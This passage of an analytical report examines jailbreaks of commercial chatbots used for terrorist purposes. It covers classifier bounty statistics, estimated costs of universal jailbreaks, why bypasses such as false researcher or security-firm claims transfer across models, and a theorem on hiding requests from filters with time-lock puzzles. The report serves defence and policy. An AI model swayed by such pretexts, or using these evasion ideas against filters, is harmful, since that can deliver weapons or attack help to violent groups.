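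$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

Luck alone would therefore produce this result about one time in eight. The same calculation for the third design in the table gives about 48 percent, so the test provides almost no evidence that the final system is more robust than that design.

The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Nobody in the bounty found a method that got the third design to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside it did find universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote and don't report whether the same experts attacked the final system, so the paid participants may have failed as much because they lacked skill as because the classifiers were strong.

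### Why narrow jailbreaks are worth less to a coach

Someone who knows a universal jailbreak can teach it once, and the people who learn it can use it on questions the teacher never thought of. Teaching a jailbreak that works on only one question is little more useful than asking the chatbot that question and passing on the answer.

Suppose a group has 50 questions and finding a new method takes 30 hours, as it did for the vulnerability in the final system. The group would need 30 hours to find one universal jailbreak, but 1,500 hours if each question needed its own method. Narrow methods are probably easier to find, so the real difference should be smaller, but someone coaching the group would still have to keep finding new ones after the lesson ended.

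The students would also have to come back for help more often. This would have slowed the Boko Haram units down, and every failed attempt would have given the provider another chance to notice the account. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped them, because they could ask their contacts abroad when a chatbot refused.

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreaks that had got past the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32.3 percent with the other. A novice wouldn't know which answers to discard. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

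None of this helps much once a universal jailbreak is circulating, because the first person to find it does all the work and everyone else can copy it until the provider fixes the weakness. A provider that makes jailbreaks hard to find therefore also has to notice them and fix the weaknesses they exploit quickly.

ARI, an American policy group, argues that the aim of security is to make attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that attackers avoid them or fail. By that standard, the classifiers can succeed without being perfect. But nobody has shown that they have stopped a coached group. The training that the former Boko Haram members described began in 2023, well before Anthropic published the first version of the classifiers.

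### How long experts need

Anthropic employees wrote both papers, so outside tests are especially valuable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, published on 18 December 2025, calls the report the institute's first public overview of how such systems are developing.

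The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Its experts took 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and they had to develop a new method. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

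This comparison covers only two systems, so it doesn't establish a steady trend. But the institute reports broader progress against biological misuse and attributes it to companies adding more layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers. Still, an organisation that can spare a specialist could put in seven hours of work in a day.

Progress was much slower on other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that finding a jailbreak for one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The same experts could therefore conclude that the model was well defended or barely defended, depending on what they asked.

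More capable models weren't reliably safer either. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks and found that the scores explained less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them.

Measuring expert hours may become less useful as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, the attacker's main cost may be the attempts themselves.

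FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak that cost less than an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, which suggests that an attacker could have broken the weakest model for less than about $140.

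An attacker can choose the weakest of these models, so strong classifiers on Claude may only send him to a competitor. They would still help if Claude could give him better answers than the chatbots that are easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is also not a guarantee for the two stronger models, since another team might find a cheaper method. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that somebody found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, though the method didn't necessarily cost less than $14,000.

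### What the classifiers leave uncovered

The published attacks on Constitutional Classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the public challenge covered only chemical weapons. Neither paper reports a test on conventional explosives or on planning an attack, the subjects the Boko Haram defectors and GAO's investigators asked about.

GAO's success against Claude in spring 2026 therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's results. A classifier trained to recognise nerve agents can't be expected to stop a plan for an ordinary bombing or for damaging the electrical grid. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives, but the hours of paid attacks in the two papers are not evidence of how well those work.

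A rule against explosives recipes should be fairly easy to write, because the forbidden content is recognisable. Writing one against attack planning is much harder, because a plan can consist of maps, opening hours, crowd sizes and travel times, which are harmless in nearly every conversation. A constitution that sorts content into allowed and forbidden categories would have to forbid this ordinary information or rely on the user's stated purpose, which could be a lie. The UK AI Security Institute likewise suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate users.

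Classifiers can block legitimate requests when a provider extends them to a subject with many harmless uses, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for dangerous cyber requests and acknowledged that many users found the model's safeguards too broad. It later published a list of the harms that the cyber classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Such a list helps security professionals understand why Claude has blocked them, but it may also show attackers where the gaps are.

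### Will jailbreaks ever be eliminated?

Anthropic has never claimed that its classifiers would stop every jailbreak. In 2025 it warned that some universal jailbreaks might get through, and in January 2026 it wrote that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. Its fullest statement came later that year in a discussion of access to Claude Fable 5, where it said it suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider" and thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

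This describes what is possible now and doesn't claim that jailbreaks can never be eliminated. It is still a notable admission, because outside and internal testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had attacked the model for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic added that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that one of its aims was to keep them narrow.

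After FAR.AI published its results, Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, also argued that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results therefore weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. A count of jailbreaks can mislead for that reason, but FAR.AI tested whether an attacker could reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, which are among the most severe kinds of misuse.

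According to AI Frontiers, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak, even though the jailbreak worked only for some cyber requests. Anthropic later restored the model worldwide and published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. A useful scale would have to consider what a jailbreak reveals as well as how many requests it works on, because a narrow jailbreak may give an attacker the only answer they still need.

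## Why the same bypasses work on different companies' chatbots

FAR.AI found that some chatbots are far harder to jailbreak than others, yet people used the same few bypasses in almost every documented case. Hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and told Gemini that they were taking part in a competition. Boko Haram's units lied to several companies' chatbots about why they wanted information, and GAO's investigators used the same common techniques on four chatbots. Four explanations are plausible: companies train their models in similar ways, nobody can reliably read a user's intentions from text, each company enforces its rules alone, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Some of these explanations have better evidence than others, and they call for different remedies.

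### Similar training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes the explanation that researchers cite most often, which is that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than developers use to teach it to refuse, so it understands some requests that it never learned to decline.

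Most of the bypasses in these cases exploit either the gap in refusal training or competing objectives. Requests in unusual encodings or languages exploit the gap. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of a research or educational purpose under competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's helpfulness. Consistent with this, Tech Against Terrorism found that models complied far more often with users who claimed to be researchers.

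Wei and colleagues tested their explanation by designing attacks based on each idea. The attacks got forbidden answers to more than 96 percent of the requests, including all 32 that the team had drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Those success rates describe models from early 2023 and are long out of date. The team also removed the part of some attacks that created the conflict between objectives, and GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers. This result is more useful today because it shows that the conflict made those attacks succeed.

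OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models separately but in the same broad stages, which would explain why the same ideas worked on both. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't help, because the conflict lies in what developers train a model to do, and a larger model may have more abilities that its refusal training never covered. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

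In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Another language model scored how helpful and harmful the replies were. They defined a prompt's strength against a model as the average score of that model's replies to it.

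They then measured how alike the models were, using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in a given model and linked them in a graph. The similarity of two models is the proportion of links that their graphs, $G_f$ and $G_{f'}$, have in common:

$$m(f, f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}.$$

A score of 1 would mean that the models agree completely about which prompts resemble each other.

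When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength against one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. For less similar pairs, it was only sometimes a good guide. When the researchers made some models more alike, jailbreaks carried over more often, which suggests that similarity is one reason they carry over.

Angell and colleagues conclude that gaps in refusal training can't fully explain why bypasses transfer between models, because the way models represent ordinary prompts also helps predict transfer. The two explanations are compatible. If two models represent text in similar ways and their developers use similar examples to train them to refuse, the models will probably generalize from those examples in similar ways and fail to refuse the same requests.

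None of the 20 models was a commercial chatbot with classifiers around it. Angell and colleagues also describe transfer as inconsistent, especially against models with a lot of safety training. Their experiment supports the idea that similar training is one reason the same bypasses work on different chatbots, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern similar training explains.

Models with similar weaknesses can still differ in how vulnerable they are. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) examined five small open-weight models and found that, in each, one direction in the model's activations accounted for most of the local shift from refusing to complying. The two Qwen models shifted to complying more easily than the one from Meta and the two from Google.

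Commercial chatbots usually share a weakness rather than a vulnerability to one particular prompt. For that reason, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built new jailbreaks from the ideas behind published ones instead of copying the prompts, as described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests.

### Honest and malicious users can send the same text

Better training can't remove every weakness, because a chatbot with only the text to go on can't distinguish an honest user from a malicious one who sends the same message. If 9,999 of every 10,000 people who ask a question are honest, refusing to answer it turns away 9,999 honest people for each malicious one it stops.

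When Timm and colleagues chose requests for their test, they left out any whose harm depended only on the purpose the user stated. Someone who wants a gun to shoot into a crowd, for instance, can ask how to get a gun without saying why. They wanted requests that would be harmful whoever sent them, but the experts who reviewed the more technical ones still partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives. Timm and colleagues suggest that those subjects may overlap more with legitimate work in education, industry and safety.

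Providers can base a rule on the user's intent or on the content requested. In LBC's *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism*, Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, said that Grok's instructions required it to refuse if the user clearly intended to build a weapon, whereas Claude's prohibited information that could be used to create one. An attacker can get around the first kind of rule simply by not revealing his intent.

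LBC's journalists asked several chatbots about chemical weapons. Grok gave them information, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot gave no usable details, and Claude ended the conversation. Specialists told LBC that such information doesn't give a person the skill to use it. Still, the test suggests that a provider can do a lot to stop users who hide their intent, on subjects where refusals would do little harm to honest users.

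### A mathematical limit on filters

Attackers can also hide the harmful request itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Their main theorem starts with $G$, a program that writes a wide variety of innocent prompts. By the theorem, there is a second program, $G'$, whose prompts can make some model, $M'$, produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than $M'$ can distinguish those prompts from the ones $G$ writes.

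The proof hides a harmful request in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. $G$ picks its words at random from many suitable ones. $G'$ uses a coded message to make the same choices, and $M'$ works backwards from the words to the message. The code relies on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. In the version Ball and colleagues use, the solver has to find

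$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which means starting with $r$, squaring it $t$ times and taking the remainder after division by $n$. The number $n$ is the product of two secret primes. The setter knows the primes and can use them as a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

For example, let $r = 2$ and $n = 33$. Someone who knows that $33 = 3 \times 11$ can work out that squaring 2 a million times leaves the same remainder on division by 33 as squaring it four times, which is 31. 33 is easy to factor, but real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to factor them. $M'$ has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the coded choices from random ones.

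The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers consider likely but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and doesn't have full access to the model's internal workings. $M'$ is built to find hidden puzzles and obey them, behaviour that Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them, as in 2016, when a thief used one to take more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network.

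Providers can still use a filter as powerful as the model, although this is expensive, or one that reads the model's activations, as the probe in Anthropic's newest classifiers does. They can also check the model's replies. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit on this, but it matters only when the harm is hard to judge, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. A filter can catch replies that are easy to recognise as harmful, which should include most bomb recipes. The theorem doesn't cover identity checks and account histories, because they use information that isn't in the prompt.

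Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorem rules out a filter guaranteed to work on every model, but a filter could still stop most attacks on a particular one. The theorem also doesn't explain the documented cases, since nobody in them is known to have used anything like a time-lock puzzle. A filter with enough computing power could solve the puzzle and find the hidden request, but no amount of computing power would let it find a malicious purpose in a message identical to an honest one.

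### Bans that stop at one company

Closing an account doesn't stop its owner from using a competitor's chatbot, and Boko Haram's units had accounts with several companies. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote CSIS's July 2026 report on AI and terrorism, told the press that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid safeguards, according to The Indian Express. The most detailed evidence for the practice is the testimony of former Boko Haram members.

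How much an attacker gains from switching depends on whether the chatbots' safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose each of three chatbots gives usable help on a third of requests, which was roughly the average in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. If the failures are independent, the probability of getting help from at least one chatbot is

$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{19}{27} \approx 0.70.$$

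If all three fail on exactly the same requests, trying all three succeeds only a third of the time.

Similar training should bring the real figure closer to a third, because chatbots with the same weaknesses tend to answer the same requests. The more alike the chatbots are, the less an attacker gains by taking a refused question to another company's chatbot. But a jailbreak that works on one is also more likely to work on the others.

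This simple model omits a lot. A real attacker can reword a question, ask it again and combine partial answers from different chatbots. He can compare their answers to find mistakes, although chatbots trained on similar text may make the same ones. These options would improve his chances of success, but each provider he signs up with is another that could notice him.

The model also assumes that the three chatbots are equally weak. If two of them helped with 2 percent of requests and the third with 60 percent, trying all three would succeed on about 62 percent, again assuming independent failures:

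$$1 - 0.98^2 \times 0.40 \approx 0.62.$$

The attacker would do nearly as well by using only the weakest chatbot.

Companies could make it harder for attackers to switch between chatbots by sharing what they know about misuse. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry-led organisation with more than 35 member companies, runs a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let one company recognise a terrorist image or video that another has already identified. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) points out that the database covers content, not signs that somebody is misusing a model. Attackers can reword a request in many ways, so matching hashes would work less well for chatbot prompts than for copies of a known video.

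GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) describes near-term plans for a central hub where members can exchange indicators of threats and develop common test scenarios. Later, GIFCT hopes to trace coordinated campaigns across platforms without revealing personal information. The tracing would focus on propaganda and recruitment at first, so it may do little about jailbreaks for some time.

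Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models and threats to them. They share it confidentially, so outsiders can't tell how often one company's warning leads another to fix the same weakness.

The main objection to sharing more is privacy. Companies can describe a jailbreak to each other without naming the person who used it, but to keep a banned user from opening an account elsewhere, they would need to share identifying details, such as a name or payment information. Someone banned by mistake could then lose access to every major chatbot without knowing why. GIFCT proposes a system that removes personal information, which avoids this danger but leaves companies unable to recognize a user who was banned elsewhere.

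According to GIFCT's working group, the limits on cooperation include legal and privacy constraints and low participation by small AI companies. The group also warns that a provider that prioritizes user privacy may be less able to monitor misuse. A provider that keeps few records will have little to share, even if the law allows sharing.

### Models that nobody can recall

Someone banned by every provider can still download a model. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face on 26 May 2026 and noted that independent developers have had little incentive to add safeguards. An attacker needs only one good model, though the count doesn't show how many would be useful to one.

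Governments also have less control over such models. Heath notes that the United States temporarily imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic could withdraw access because the models ran on computers it controlled, but no developer can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Even FAR.AI's testers used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write many of the harmful requests for their test, and they chose open-weight models to help rate the technical ones because commercial models frequently refused.

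Open-weight models can also help people attack commercial chatbots. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which jailbreaks developed on open models worked on closed ones. An attacker can practise on his own computer without risking an account ban, and the provider sees only his final attempts. The method is unreliable because many jailbreaks don't carry over to well-defended models.

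Providers might be able to use transfer too. The same paper raises the question of whether jailbreaks that work on a large model also work on a small one and whether this could help with defence. If jailbreaks usually work on both, a provider could try each prompt on a small, cheap model first and block those that produce a harmful answer.

The availability of open-weight models explains little about why bypasses recur in the documented cases, because the hackers, the Boko Haram units and GAO's investigators all got help from commercial chatbots. It matters more because it limits what companies can achieve by improving those chatbots.

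### How much the providers differ

Timm and colleagues found that leading chatbots are not equally easy to jailbreak, which suggests that similar training is not the whole explanation. They tested 1,500 combinations of known techniques on each company's flagship model, 1,000 chosen at random by a program and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

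| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

Errors in the automated grading can't explain differences this large. People checked a sample of 600 replies and found that the grader had missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2 percent of the failures as successes. The true totals for the two weaker models may therefore be higher.

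The zeros don't rule out such weaknesses in the other two models. If 0.3 percent of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still include none that worked about 5 percent of the time, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that rate would mean more than 300,000 that work. The test also excluded attacks in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies, as GAO's investigators did when they got past the safeguards on earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT.

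Companies that start with similar training can end up with very different products, and their extra layers of protection probably explain much of the difference. Timm and colleagues found failures that they say developers could prevent with methods others have already described publicly and deployed. These include separate checks on the user's input, the model's reasoning and its reply.

Making a model harder to jailbreak on one subject doesn't necessarily make it harder to jailbreak on others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

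In the same test, about 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. But for the two weaker models, the expert did best on the same subjects where random choices did best (the correlation was 0.93). The expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones. If that is also true of people who coach attackers, fixing the common weaknesses would leave them with much less to teach.

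Timm and colleagues chose requests that would be harmful whoever sent them, so their results mainly measure how well each company blocks clearly forbidden content. The results don't show that any company has solved the problem of hidden intent.

### Weighing the remedies

Juelich proposed testing chatbots against coached groups. If one group tried several companies' chatbots, the testers could record which methods worked on more than one and whether any provider noticed when they switched. Heath recommends regular tests focused on terrorism, with outside experts and a mixture of public and confidential results. He tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, so he has relevant experience but also stands to benefit from more testing. GIFCT's working group warns that the quality of such tests varies drastically. Companies would also still have to fix the weaknesses that the tests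 find.

Heath also wants companies and governments to set up a system for collecting, checking and distributing jailbreak patterns and other signs of misuse. He suggests modelling it on the centres through which many industries share security warnings. CSIS and War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and security, also call for permanent arrangements to share information between governments and AI companies. A warning about a weakness should help other providers even if the next attacker uses different words. But a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers, so its managers would have to restrict access. Small companies, which may need the warnings most, may also find it hardest to meet the conditions for receiving them.

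Reporting users to the police could stop an individual who reveals a target or a date. But very few users are planning violence, so monitoring will produce many false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. To use invented numbers, suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning attacks, and its monitoring flags 90 percent of those and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one report in 100 would concern an attacker.

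Human reviewers could discard most false alarms before anyone contacts the police, but they would have to read many private conversations to do it. CSIS warns that officials may trust a system's output even when the evidence is weak, and recommends judicial review and transparent oversight of AI systems used in counterterrorism. Reporting would have had less effect on Boko Haram's units than on a lone plotter in a city, because the units were already at war with the state and had software to hide their location. Intelligence agencies might still have learned something from the reports.

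Few legal duties apply directly to terrorists' use of chatbots. Heath says that, of the public bodies he reviewed, only the European Union's AI Office has real enforcement power, including the power to demand access to models, and even there terrorism isn't a separate category of risk. A bill in the US Congress would require intelligence officials to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year for six years but impose no duties on developers. Existing European rules give platforms an hour to remove terrorist content after an official alert, which works for public posts but not for a private answer the user has already read.

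Hall expects Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, will eventually need the power to regulate chatbots' standing instructions. Ofcom could then stop a company from telling its chatbot to refuse only when a user's intent is clear. But better instructions wouldn't make a model robust against jailbreaks, so a regulator would also have to test how the product behaves.

The strongest argument for a legal minimum is that attackers can choose the weakest provider. In the earlier example, the three chatbots helped with 2, 2 and 60 percent of requests. If the two stronger companies stopped every harmful answer, an attacker who tried all three would still succeed 60 percent of the time. If the weakest company matched the other two, the attacker's success rate would fall to about 6 percent, since $1 - 0.98^3 \approx 0.06$. Voluntary promises may not produce that improvement. In July 2026, the Future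 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the companies' commitments had mostly weakened over the previous year, according to the Indian Express.

A legal minimum would apply only where a government could enforce it, and GIFCT's working group warns that attackers exploit countries with looser rules. A minimum would also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Once jailbreaking the weakest commercial chatbot is harder than running a comparable open-weight model, further improvements to commercial safeguards will mostly push capable attackers towards the open-weight model.
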